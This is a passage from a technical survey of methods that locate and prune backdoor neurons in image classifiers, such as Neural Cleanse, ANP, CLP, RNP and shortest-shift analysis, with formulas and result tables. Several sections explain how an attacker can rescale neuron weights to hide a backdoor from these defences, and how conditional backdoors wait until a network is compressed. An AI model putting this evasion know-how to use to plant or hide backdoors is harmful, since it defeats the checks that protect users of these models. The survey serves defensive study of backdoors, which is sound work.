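In the BadNets network that Zheng and colleagues used to introduce TAC, most of the channels with extreme TAC also had abnormally high scores. But the bound describes the worst possible change to an image, which may look nothing like the trigger. Xu and colleagues also note that estimates of Lipschitz constants tend to be too high.

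CLP reduced average attack success from 98.72% to 2.81% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and from 97.47% to 1.89% over seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 0.67 and 1.04 points, respectively. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. ANP, which was given 500 clean images, reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 only to 18.23%, mostly because it failed on the all-to-all attack. Without that attack, its average is 6.9%.

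Some of the other comparisons in the paper are doubtful. For three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, the table lists the same accuracy and attack success for ANP and a method called NAD. For the blended attack, it reports that Fine-Pruning left 90.92% accuracy and 3.24% attack success, but *Pre-activation Distributions* reports 70.92% accuracy and 90.92% attack success for a network that started with the same accuracy and attack success. At least some of these numbers are probably copying errors.

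Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well across architectures, although the best value for one VGG network was about 9. A defender with no data cannot measure accuracy, so cannot tell whether the value is wrong. The clean-label attack had the narrowest range of safe values, perhaps because its channels amplify less. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning also looks for large weights, but it uses clean data.

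### Busy neurons and rescaled neurons

Some of these scores, but not all, have trouble with a backdoor neuron that also responds to clean images of the target class. Attackers can also disguise a neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive constant $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$. This changes the neuron's activation and the size of its weights but not the network's output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$.

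| Method | Backdoor neuron that is busy on target-class images | Can rescaling hide the neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Finds it if accuracy does not depend on it | No |
| Fine-Pruning | Passes over it, unless its average over all classes is low | Yes |
| Maximum activation | Finds it, along with strongly active ordinary neurons | Yes |
| Entropy | Finds it, but can confuse it with ordinary class detectors | No |
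| Batch-normalisation statistics | Finds it if the trigger shifts its mean or variance | No |
| CLP | Finds it if its weights are unusually large | Yes |

Fine-Pruning is the method most likely to miss a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean images. It would still prune neuron 4 in the invented four-neuron network, because that neuron's average activation is low. ANP measures a neuron's sensitivity, which activity on clean images does not hide. Pruning neuron 4 leaves every clean prediction correct, so ANP's clean-loss term does little to preserve it. If the network needed neuron 4 to recognise class T, that term would push the neuron's mask back up.

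Entropy can instead flag benign neurons. Neuron 3 in the invented network has an activation of 3 on T-inputs and 0.2 on the others, so its activations form two groups even without a trigger. In a ten-class dataset, a neuron that detects frogs can look just like a backdoor neuron in a network with 10% poisoning. The assumption that benign neurons have roughly Gaussian pre-activations is therefore least plausible in deep layers, where neurons tend to respond to particular classes.

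The batch-normalisation comparison avoids this because ordinary activity on clean images affects both the stored statistics and the new ones. Suppose a tenth of the invented network's training images were triggered A- and B-inputs, and the network stored the mean and variance of each penultimate neuron. Neuron 4 would have a divergence of 0.62, even though it is active on every clean input, and the other three would have divergences of 0.004 or less.

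CLP does not measure activity, so a second use neither hides a channel nor protects it from pruning. Rescaling is a more serious weakness. An attacker could halve a backdoor channel's incoming weights and double its outgoing ones to bring its score back into the normal range. Enlarging the incoming weights instead would make a dormant neuron appear active in Fine-Pruning's measurements. Rescaling would not affect ANP, which uses relative changes, or the two statistical methods, whose comparisons of distributions do not depend on scale.

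### Tests since 2025

Researchers still use these methods as standard baselines. Iwahana and colleagues included Fine-Pruning, CLP and ANP among their eight removal methods, and *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) compares its defence with ten others, including Fine-Pruning, ANP and entropy-based pruning.

Some recent tests have produced far weaker results than the original papers. *TARE* (2026) retested ANP with the original budget and number of steps, pruning as much as possible without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. Under this rule, ANP cleared only 3 of 14 backdoors, and average attack success was still 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% cleared 5 of 8 backdoors but destroyed the network in 2 of the 8 cases. ANP's result can therefore depend on a stopping rule that a defender has to choose without seeing the attack success rate.

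Fine-Pruning has also done poorly outside image classification. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied it to a backdoored network that generates molecules. Attack success was 95% after pruning 10% of the neurons, 67% after pruning 20%, and 54% after pruning 30%. Going from 20% to 30% also lowered the share of valid molecules on clean inputs from 97% to 86%.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the pruning threshold from 10% to 90% on several object detector architectures and found no useful compromise between reducing attack success and preserving detection. For three of the architectures, attack success fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50% to 70%, where the detectors had largely stopped working. Pruning increased the success of attacks that make objects disappear, because a damaged detector misses more objects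 anyway.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP as baselines for models that combine images and text, and applies them only to the adapter, a small trained module that contains the backdoor. It sets ANP's budget to 0.012 and its pruning threshold to 0.5, whereas Wu and Wang used 0.4 and 0.2. A defender who moves to a new kind of network therefore has to choose these settings again, with only clean accuracy as a guide.

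## Substitutes for the unknown trigger built from clean data

A defender needs the trigger to calculate trigger-activated change (TAC). Without it, the defender can build a substitute that affects the network similarly and measure how the neurons respond. The substitute can be a pattern in the image, a copy of the network trained to fail, or a shift in the penultimate activations.

### Reconstructing the trigger as an image

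For trigger inversion in *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues describe the unknown trigger by a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, as in the formula for a patch trigger. For each class $t$ they minimise

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x\in X} L\big(f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\,t\big) + \lambda\sum m$$

over a set $X$ of clean images. The left-hand term is small when the network assigns the altered images to $t$. The right-hand term adds up the mask values of all pixels, so it measures how much of the image the pattern covers. During the search, the program adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

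For every class, even in a clean network, there is a pattern that makes the network predict that class when pasted onto other images. A picture of a cat pasted over the whole image, for example, will make any good classifier predict "cat". But in a backdoored network, the real trigger sends images to the target class, so the smallest pattern for that class should be no larger than the trigger. The other classes have no trigger and usually need larger patterns.

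Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. If $r_t$ is the size of the mask for class $t$ and $\tilde r$ the median size over all classes, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|r_t - \tilde r|}{1.4826\cdot \mathrm{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median of the distances $|r_t-\tilde r|$. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes have a Gaussian distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. Suppose the patterns for nine classes of a ten-class network cover 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 90 pixels, and the pattern for the tenth covers 15. The median is 67.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the tenth class has an index of 2.8.

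Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face classifiers with a Trojan backdoor, for which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face network and one class in another.

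The search took 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and completing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

### Ranking neurons by their response

To find the neurons involved, Wang and colleagues compare each penultimate-layer neuron's activation on clean images with its activation on images containing the reconstructed trigger. This in effect estimates TAC using the reconstructed trigger in place of the real one. The table gives the average activation of the top-ranked 1% of neurons.

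| Network | Clean images | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| German traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| YouTube faces | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| PubFig faces | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan, square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan, watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

In the four networks with a white-square trigger, the reconstructed trigger activated these neurons 75% to 89% as strongly as the real one did. In the two Trojan networks, it activated them only about half as strongly. The reconstructed Trojan triggers also looked different from the real ones, sat elsewhere in the image, and had masks only an eleventh to a sixth as large.

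These neurons' average activation on clean images was 9% to 25% of its value with the real trigger. The averages cover all classes, so they do not show whether the activation came from images of the target class.

Wang and colleagues report that the top 1% of neurons are enough for the attack, because it still works with all other neurons set to zero. This is a weak test, since zeroing those neurons also removes the evidence for every other class. In the invented four-neuron network, keeping only neuron 4 gives T a logit of 1.2 and A a logit of 0 on a clean A-input, so the network predicts T even without the trigger. The replacement test from *UNICORN* avoids this problem by replacing the other neurons' activations with activations from clean images.

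In the traffic-sign network, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the neurons in the penultimate layer to bring attack success close to zero, which lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Evidently many lower-ranked neurons could still carry the backdoor after the top 1% were pruned. In the YouTube network, whose penultimate layer has only 160 neurons, pruning until attack success reached 1.6% lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%.

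Pruning worked much better in the last convolutional layer, where attack success fell below 1% in all four networks with a white square trigger, while accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues pruned at most 8% of the neurons. They found this layer by trying several, and a defender can do the same, using the reconstructed trigger to measure attack success.

That measure can be misleading. In the Trojan network with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would see only the first figure and might well conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone. Retraining the whole network to ignore the reconstructed trigger reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

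### Triggers that inversion misses

The outlier test relies on the trigger being small compared with the patterns for ordinary classes. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4×4 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, to 16×16. Beyond 14×14, the pattern for the target class was no longer unusually small. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube network, but only up to 18% in the digit network, which has far fewer classes. When a network has many classes, moving all images into an ordinary class takes a larger pattern, so a large trigger is still small by comparison.

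Having several target classes causes a similar problem. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had separate triggers, the test became unreliable because small patterns were no longer rare. The searches still recovered triggers for all the target classes, so a defender could have found them by inspecting every pattern.

If nine triggers lead to the same target class, one search recovers only one of them, so a neuron ranking based on the recovered pattern could miss neurons that respond to the other eight. Wang and colleagues repeated the search after retraining the network to ignore each recovered trigger, and three rounds reduced the success rates of all nine triggers to below 5%. For source-specific backdoors, they search for a pattern for each pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. This worked on a digit network with one source class.

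A single pattern and mask also describe some triggers poorly, such as those that differ from image to image. ShapPruning's success against the input-aware attack and WaNet shows that a poor copy of the trigger can still activate the right neurons, but the Trojan results show that it does not always do so.

### Training the network to fail on clean images

A defender can avoid guessing the form of the trigger by changing the network instead of the image. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, start by making the backdoored network forget its ordinary task. Their method, RNP, has four steps:

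1. Take a small set of clean images, such as 500 for CIFAR-10, and adjust all the weights so that the loss on them rises. Stop when accuracy falls to the level of guessing. This is called unlearning.
2. Record which class the unlearned network now predicts for the clean images. RNP takes this to be the attacker's target.
3. Freeze the unlearned weights, give every filter a mask that starts at 1, and adjust the masks between 0 and 1 so that the loss on the same images falls again.
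4. Go back to the original network and prune the filters whose masks ended lowest, continuing until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

Li and colleagues explain the third step as a repair in which the network reuses its backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. A simpler explanation is that the masks correct the network's tendency, after unlearning, to assign clean images to the target class. The masks start at their maximum, so they can lower the loss only by turning filters down, and turning down the filters that favour the target class is an obvious way to make this correction.

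Unlearning and recovery must work at different levels of detail, because a recovery step that could adjust every weight could reverse the unlearning. When Li and colleagues used the same level of detail for both steps, the backdoor features barely changed. Recovery without unlearning did not reduce attack success either.

With 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.34% to 5.03%, while accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. After ANP, the pruning method based on small harmful changes to the weights, the average success rate was 14.25%. RNP pruned 41 neurons for BadNets, 28 for a blended trigger and 155 for a feature-collision attack, which makes triggered and clean images similar inside the network. It pruned fewer neurons than ANP in every case. The two methods differed most on the feature-collision attack, which succeeded 1.80% of the time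 after RNP and 74.75% after ANP.

When RNP used 10% of the training set as clean data instead of 1%, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to less than 30% for the input-aware and label-consistent attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that these attacks' triggers resemble clean features, so that stronger unlearning leads RNP to prune clean neurons. They also report that RNP has difficulty when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, and with compact architectures such as EfficientNet.

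### Why unlearning reaches the backdoor

In their 2024 conference paper *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues studied how training on clean images alone can involve the backdoor. They unlearned the same backdoored network in two ways. Clean unlearning raises the loss on clean images with their true labels. Poison unlearning raises the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, so it requires the trigger.

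They measured how far each neuron moved with the neuron weight change (NWC). If $\theta_{ki}$ is weight $i$ of neuron $k$ before unlearning and $\hat\theta_{ki}$ is the same weight afterwards,

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \big|\hat\theta_{ki}-\theta_{ki}\big| .$$

In the last convolutional layer of networks with four different backdoors, the neurons that changed most under clean unlearning also tended to change most under poison unlearning. Poison unlearning destroys the backdoor, so a neuron that changes a lot under it probably matters to the attack. A defender can therefore use clean images to estimate which neurons would change most under poison unlearning.

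Lin and colleagues also found that clean unlearning raised the neurons' activations on triggered images, while poison unlearning lowered them. Activations on clean images changed little in either case.

The loss formula for the penultimate layer suggests why. On an image of class $y$, unlearning pushes the activation of neuron $i$ in the direction

$$\sum_c p_c\,(w_{ci}-w_{yi}),$$

which raises neurons that support the most probable wrong classes. In the invented network, the most probable wrong class for both A- and B-inputs is T. On the A-input, this formula gives −0.033 for neuron 1 and +0.030 for neuron 4. The B-input pushes neuron 4 up by the same amount and neuron 1 up by 0.013, so the pushes on neuron 1 partly cancel while those on neuron 4 add up. Clean T-inputs push neuron 4 down, but they are a small minority in a dataset with many classes.

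Poison unlearning on the triggered A-input gives neuron 4 a value of −0.118, the largest in magnitude of the four. Both kinds of unlearning therefore act strongly on neuron 4, but in opposite directions. NWC does not include the direction, so the two sets of changes are positively correlated.

Strongly connected ordinary neurons would also change a lot under almost any training, so a large NWC does not prove that a neuron belongs to the backdoor. Lin and colleagues accept that the neurons with the highest NWC may contribute to clean accuracy. Their defence, TSBD, therefore zeroes only the most-changed weights in those neurons. It then retrains the network with a penalty on large gradients, because ordinary retraining tended to revive the backdoor.

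An attacker can also hide a neuron from this score by rescaling its weights. If the incoming weights are made ten times larger and the outgoing weights ten times smaller, the gradients for the incoming weights shrink tenfold, so those weights change less during unlearning and the neuron falls in the ranking.

### Pruning the channels that change most

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues use unlearning only to find the target class. They average the unlearned network's log-probability for each class over clean images and choose the class with the highest average. This always identified the right class in their tests.

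They then return to the backdoored network and train it on clean images to keep away from that class $c$. For images of other classes, they add the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\ \ell_c - \max_{j\neq c}\ell_j + 3\Big),$$

which is zero only when the logit of $c$ is at least 3 below the highest logit of the other classes. They leave images of class $c$ out of the ordinary classification loss for the time being. A further penalty applies to any image whose true class does not lead by at least 0.5. The aim is to make the gap so wide that the trigger can no longer close it.

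To decide which channels to prune, Yang and colleagues compare the output weights to $c$ before and after this training:

$$s_i = \big|w_{ci}^{\text{after}} - w_{ci}^{\text{before}}\big| .$$

They set all output weights of the highest-scoring penultimate channels to zero, and a short final round of training then restores accuracy on class $c$. The weights stay at zero during this training, which is meant to stop the backdoor from returning through the same channels.

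However, the score may not pick out backdoor neurons. In a single training step, the change in $w_{ci}$ is proportional to the neuron's activation on the clean images, because $z_i$ is the derivative of $\ell_c$ with respect to that weight. The score therefore tends to favour neurons that are highly active on images of other classes. In the invented network, T's logit is already 4.6 below the highest logit on A- and B-inputs, so the margin penalty is zero. The first step of ordinary training on these images would change T's weights from neurons 1 and 2 about four times as much as its weight from neuron 4. Over many steps the earlier layers change too, so the final ranking could be better.

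Logit-Margin Repulsion reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to between 0.17% and 0.93% for BadNets, Trojan, WaNet, DFST, SIG, a blended trigger and a label-consistent attack. The margin training could account for much of this effect, so the results do not establish that the pruned channels carried these backdoors.

Yang and colleagues also designed their method for conditional backdoors, which stay inactive until the user compresses the network. Depending on the attack, the backdoor activates when weights are rounded to fewer bits or when some are pruned. Before compression, the network classifies triggered images correctly, so even a defender who had the trigger would find no successful attack to trace.

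Different research groups have obtained very different results with RNP. The table shows attack success after RNP in three tests on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The 2025 figures come from Iwahana and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Yang and colleagues.

| Attack | Original test (2023) | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.20% | 6.90% | 0.76% |
| Trojan | 2.23% | 99.93% | 3.04% |
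| Blended | 0.33% | 89.07% | 1.16% |
| Input-aware | 15.24% | 1.27% | 11.64% |
| WaNet | 10.98% | 87.78% | 0.61% |
| DFST | 4.61% | – | 99.86% |

In the 2025 test, Iwahana and colleagues pruned filters with mask values below a fixed threshold, whereas the original RNP method keeps pruning as long as accuracy remains acceptable. Accuracy fell by only 0.17 points on average, which suggests that RNP could have pruned more filters. The stopping rule does not obviously explain the 2026 result for DFST.

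Iwahana and colleagues had even more trouble with TSBD. After the defence, the BadNets network had an attack success rate of 91.38% and an accuracy of 29.22%. This was not a full test of TSBD, because they had replaced its special retraining with ordinary retraining after the original version sharply reduced accuracy.

### The smallest shift in the penultimate layer

Iwahana and colleagues do without both the reconstructed image and the unlearned network. They look for a single vector $s_k$ that sends every clean image to class $k$ when they add it to the penultimate activations. Among all such vectors they take the shortest:

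$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\big(z(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i .$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector of output weights to class $k$, and $z(x_i)$ holds the activations on clean image $x_i$. Each constraint requires the logit of class $k$ to be at least as high as that of class $j$ on one image. The formula omits the biases, which would only add constants. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so every local minimum is global.

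With $n$ images and $C$ classes there are $n(C-1)$ constraints, or 22,500 for 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. But the same shift applies to every image, so for each rival class $j$ only the hardest image matters. Write

$$m_j = \max_i\big\{-(w_k-w_j)^\top z(x_i)\big\}$$

for the largest deficit that class $k$ has against $j$ on any image. If $V_k$ is the matrix whose rows are the differences $w_k-w_j$, the program becomes

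$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_k s_k \ge m,$$

with only $C-1$ constraints, nine for CIFAR-10. The reduction is exact, but it makes the result sensitive to single images. One image that the network classifies with unusual confidence can set $m_j$ for the whole dataset.

A solution is guaranteed if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes and the rows of $V_k$ are linearly independent. The CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough neurons, but the YouTube network that Wang and colleagues tested has only 160 penultimate neurons for 1,283 classes, so the method might find no shift for some classes.

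Iwahana and colleagues solve the dual problem, which has one variable $\lambda_j$ per rival class instead of one per neuron:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \lambda^\top m - \tfrac12\big\|V_k^\top\lambda\big\|_2^2, \qquad s_k = V_k^\top\lambda = \sum_{j\neq k}\lambda_j\,(w_k-w_j).$$

Under the same conditions, both problems have the same optimal value, so the second formula gives the shortest shift. A rival class has a positive $\lambda_j$ only if the shift barely overtakes it on its hardest image.

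In the formula for $s_k$, the shift for neuron $i$ is a weighted sum of the gaps between its output weight to $k$ and its output weights to the other classes. Clean images affect only how these gaps are weighted. A backdoor neuron that is inactive on every clean image can therefore still have a large shift, whereas the relative attribution that Sikka and colleagues use would miss it.

### A shift for each class in the invented network

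For class T in the invented network, the hardest images are the clean A-input against class A and the clean B-input against class B. On each, T's logit is 1.4 and the winning logit is 6, so both deficits are 4.6. The rows of $V_T$ are (−2, 0, 1, 3) and (0, −2, 1, 3), and the solution has $\lambda = 0.19$ for both. The table compares the resulting shift with the trigger's real effect on A- and B-inputs.

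| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest shift to T | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Real trigger change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The shift correctly points to neuron 4. It also changes the other three neurons, which the trigger does not affect, and it is only about half as long as the real change.

The shortest shifts to A and B are both 1.93 long, so T is the easiest class to reach. In the benign version of the network, which has no backdoor, the lengths are 2.16 for T and 2.18 for A and B, so all three classes are about equally hard to reach.

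### Finding the target class from the lengths

A defender has to calculate a shift for every class and then decide which class, if any, is the target. Iwahana and colleagues expect backdoor training to move the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images of other classes, which should make its shift shorter. They standardise the lengths,

$$z_k = \frac{\|s_k\|_2-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all classes, and report a class if $z_k$ falls below a threshold. They tested one clean network and six backdoored ones for each dataset. The table gives the lowest value in each network.

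| Dataset | Classes | Clean network | Backdoored networks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −2.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | −1.52 | −4.65 to −2.66 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −6.85 to −4.18 | −3.5 |

The lowest value belonged to the real target class in all 18 backdoored networks, and the second-lowest was always much closer to the mean. The test also worked when Iwahana and colleagues changed the target class on CIFAR-10. The evidence on false alarms is thin because they tested only one clean network per dataset. A threshold of −2.0 would have produced a false alarm on Tiny ImageNet.

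The threshold has to vary because the number of classes limits how low $z_k$ can go. With $C$ classes, the lowest possible value is $-\sqrt{C-1}$, which is −3 for ten classes and −2 for five. A threshold of −2.0 could never flag any of the five-class networks in TrojAI's first round. In both invented three-class networks, the lowest value is −1.41, although T's shift is much shorter than the others in one and almost the same length in the other.

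The test also fails on CIFAR-10 when there are two target classes. If their shifts are equally short, neither class can have a value below −2. Iwahana and colleagues leave networks with several target classes to future work.

### Is the trigger's effect really minimal?

The method uses the shortest shift to the target class as a stand-in for TAC. Iwahana and colleagues argue that an attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice, so the change it causes in the penultimate layer must also be small.

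The second step does not follow, because a network can amplify a small change in the pixels. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning assumes that backdoor channels do this. Training also tends to push triggered images past the boundary of the target class, because the loss on them keeps falling as the target logit's lead grows. The real trigger will therefore usually change the activations more than is needed to reach the target class. In the invented network, raising neuron 4 by 1.53 would be enough, but the trigger raises it by 2.6.

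The direction of the shift has better support than its length. During backdoor training, each triggered image pushes the penultimate activations in the direction

$$\sum_{c\neq t} p_c\,(w_t-w_c),$$

by the same formula that explains why one neuron can have two uses. This is a sum of the same weight differences that make up the shortest shift, again with no negative coefficients. The two directions should therefore often be similar, whether or not the trigger's effect is small. They need not be identical, because the earlier layers cannot move every neuron freely. Some shifts are also impossible for any image to produce, since lowering a neuron whose activation is already zero would make it negative, which a ReLU does not allow.

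An attacker can exploit the method's dependence on length by rescaling a neuron. If the attacker triples neuron 4's activations and divides its output weight by three, the shortest shift to T is 2.30 long, compared with 2.22 for A and B, so T is no longer the closest class. The shift also gives neurons 3 and 4 the same value, 1.15, although neuron 4's real TAC has risen to 7.8.

### Agreement with the real trigger

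Iwahana and colleagues found that the shift correlated strongly with the true TAC of penultimate-layer neurons in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also measured TAC coverage, which is how many of the neurons with the highest TAC each method places in its own top group of the same size, for groups of different sizes.

RNP was the most consistent of the earlier methods, with high coverage for small groups on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs but low coverage on Tiny ImageNet. The shortest shift had high coverage for small groups on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the shortest shift, because that method works only in the penultimate layer, where Iwahana and colleagues measured the overlap. RNP and the other pruning methods also score filters in earlier layers, but the measurement doesn't count any backdoor they find there.

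Iwahana and colleagues used such a ranking to prune the top neurons, with a quota of a fifth of the neurons. They tested pruning alone and pruning followed by retraining on clean data. Their preferred defence retrains the network without pruning, so that it classifies clean images correctly both with and without the shift. The table gives average attack success over the six attacks.

| Dataset | Pruning | Pruning and retraining | Retraining with the shift |
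|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.02% | 47.87% | 2.43% |
| German traffic signs | 34.95% | 58.66% | 2.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.84% | 0.17% | 0.41% |

Retraining with the shift lowered accuracy by 1.49 points on CIFAR-10, 0.29 on traffic signs and 3.28 on Tiny ImageNet. It was not the best defence on every dataset. FT-SAM, which does not identify any neurons, reduced average attack success to 2.02% on CIFAR-10 with slightly higher accuracy, but did much worse on traffic signs, where average attack success was 34.09%.

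Retraining can keep attack success low even without the exact shift. In another experiment, Iwahana and colleagues skipped the search for the target class and used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each step of the retraining. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 4.73%, but accuracy was 1.62 points lower than with the target class's shift.

The pruning results are more informative about location. Nearly half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 survived the removal of a fifth of the neurons in the penultimate layer, even though the ranking agreed well with TAC. For BadNets on traffic signs, pruning reduced attack success from 100% to 0.30%, but retraining on clean images brought it back to 98.81%. Those images contained no triggers, so the network cannot have relearned the backdoor from scratch. Earlier layers were probably still detecting the trigger, and retraining let their signal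 reach the target logit through the remaining neurons.

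## Backdoors that are not confined to a few neurons

Even when a ranking agrees well with TAC, there may be no short list of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor. A list is incomplete if it leaves out neurons that can carry the attack without the listed ones, and wrong if the listed neurons do not carry the backdoor. It is meaningless if so many neurons contribute equally that those at the top of the ranking hardly differ from the rest.

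For example, suppose that an image's target logit is 6 below the logit of its true class. The trigger raises each of 200 penultimate neurons by 0.1, and each neuron's weight to the target exceeds its weight to the true class by 0.5. Each neuron then adds 0.05 to the margin between the two logits. Together they add 10, which puts the target 4 ahead, so the attack succeeds. If pruning has no other effect on the margin, the defender can stop the attack by removing any 81 of the 200 neurons, but no fewer.

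### Triggers that change the whole face

Researchers have tested most localisation methods on small patches. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used triggers that change a whole face. Four were photo-app filters that made a person appear older, younger, smiling or wearing make-up, and altered 78% to 88% of the image. The other four were natural expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. At the higher of two poisoning rates, the filters succeeded on 68% to 95% of test images and the expressions on 60% to 90%, though each expression's figure comes from only ten images.

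In all eight networks, one for each trigger, several neurons in the penultimate layer had high activations on triggered faces. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that ABS, which stimulates one neuron at a time, would miss these backdoors. They could not test this because the available ABS program worked only on CIFAR-10.

Several active neurons defeat ABS only if the backdoor needs them active at once. Activations alone do not show whether this backdoor does, or which neurons it depends on. Pruning the most active neurons, first one at a time and then in groups, would show both.

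A list with only one of these neurons would probably be incomplete, but a list of several could still be short. Finding them without the trigger may be harder. Neural Cleanse identified the right target class in only one of the eight networks. In five of the eight, the pattern it reconstructed for the real target class never worked, so a neuron ranking based on that pattern could easily be wrong. Part of the difficulty is that each filter backdoor worked on only one person's face, while Neural Cleanse normally looks for a pattern that works on every class.

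### Pruning the quietest neurons in spiking networks

Pruning can also fail when a backdoor uses neurons that are also active on clean inputs. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Poisoning* with spiking neural networks, in which each neuron adds up its inputs over time and emits a pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The inputs came from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate, timestamped event.

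The trigger changes only when events occur. One version moves all the events in a recording into one of 16 time steps, so each pixel still has the same number of events. In this clean-label attack, the researchers altered 10% of the target-class recordings in two datasets and 50% in the third, and left every label correct. At least one version of the trigger succeeded every time in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

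Riaño and colleagues then applied the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning. They ranked the neurons in the penultimate spiking layer by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings and removed the least active first, about 1% of the layer at a time. They stopped once accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. The table gives the average losses over three training runs, with standard errors.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success lost (points) |
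|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| N-MNIST (digits) | Transformer | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture (gestures) | Convolutional | 5 ± 1 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture (gestures) | Transformer | 5 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | Convolutional | 4 ± 0 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | Transformer | 4 ± 0 | 28 ± 27 |

Pruning had no effect on the attack in three of the six combinations. The two largest reductions varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence of a benefit.

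Riaño and colleagues explain that clean-label poisoning does not alter the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that already do ordinary work. They did not measure how much the trigger and the ordinary work share neurons. The same argument would apply to dirty-label poisoning, which also changes the weights only through ordinary training.

Another possible explanation is that the ranking averages each neuron's firing over all 16 time steps. A neuron could fire steadily on clean recordings and in a single burst on triggered ones, yet have the same average rate on both. Its activity on clean recordings would protect it from pruning even if it contributed little to the network's normal task.

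A different test shows that the trigger did change these neurons' firing rates. Spectral Signatures, a method for finding poisoned training data, finds the direction in which the average firing rates of all the neurons vary most. In the convolutional N-MNIST network, this direction perfectly separated the recordings squeezed into one time step from the clean ones, although pruning the quietest neurons had not weakened the attack. The quietest neurons were therefore the wrong ones to prune, but pruning a different set may work. Ranking the neurons by TAC and pruning the top ones would test this.

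The researchers left out Fine-Pruning's second stage, retraining on clean data, because they expected it to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. That expectation is doubtful, since in the original Fine-Pruning tests retraining completely removed a face backdoor that shared its neurons with the ordinary task. But an attacker who knows the defence can make the backdoor neurons harder to separate from the others.

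### A direction instead of a list

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) also describes a backdoor by a direction in activation space. This direction, $d$, is the vector of signed TAC values for the penultimate layer, scaled to length one. If a few neurons carry the backdoor, most entries of $d$ are close to zero. In the invented four-neuron network, $d$ is (0, 0, 0, 1), so it contains the same information as the list of neurons. In the example with 200 equal neurons, each has an entry of about 0.07. Pruning ten of them removes only 5% of the trigger's effect on the margin, but the direction still describes the whole effect.

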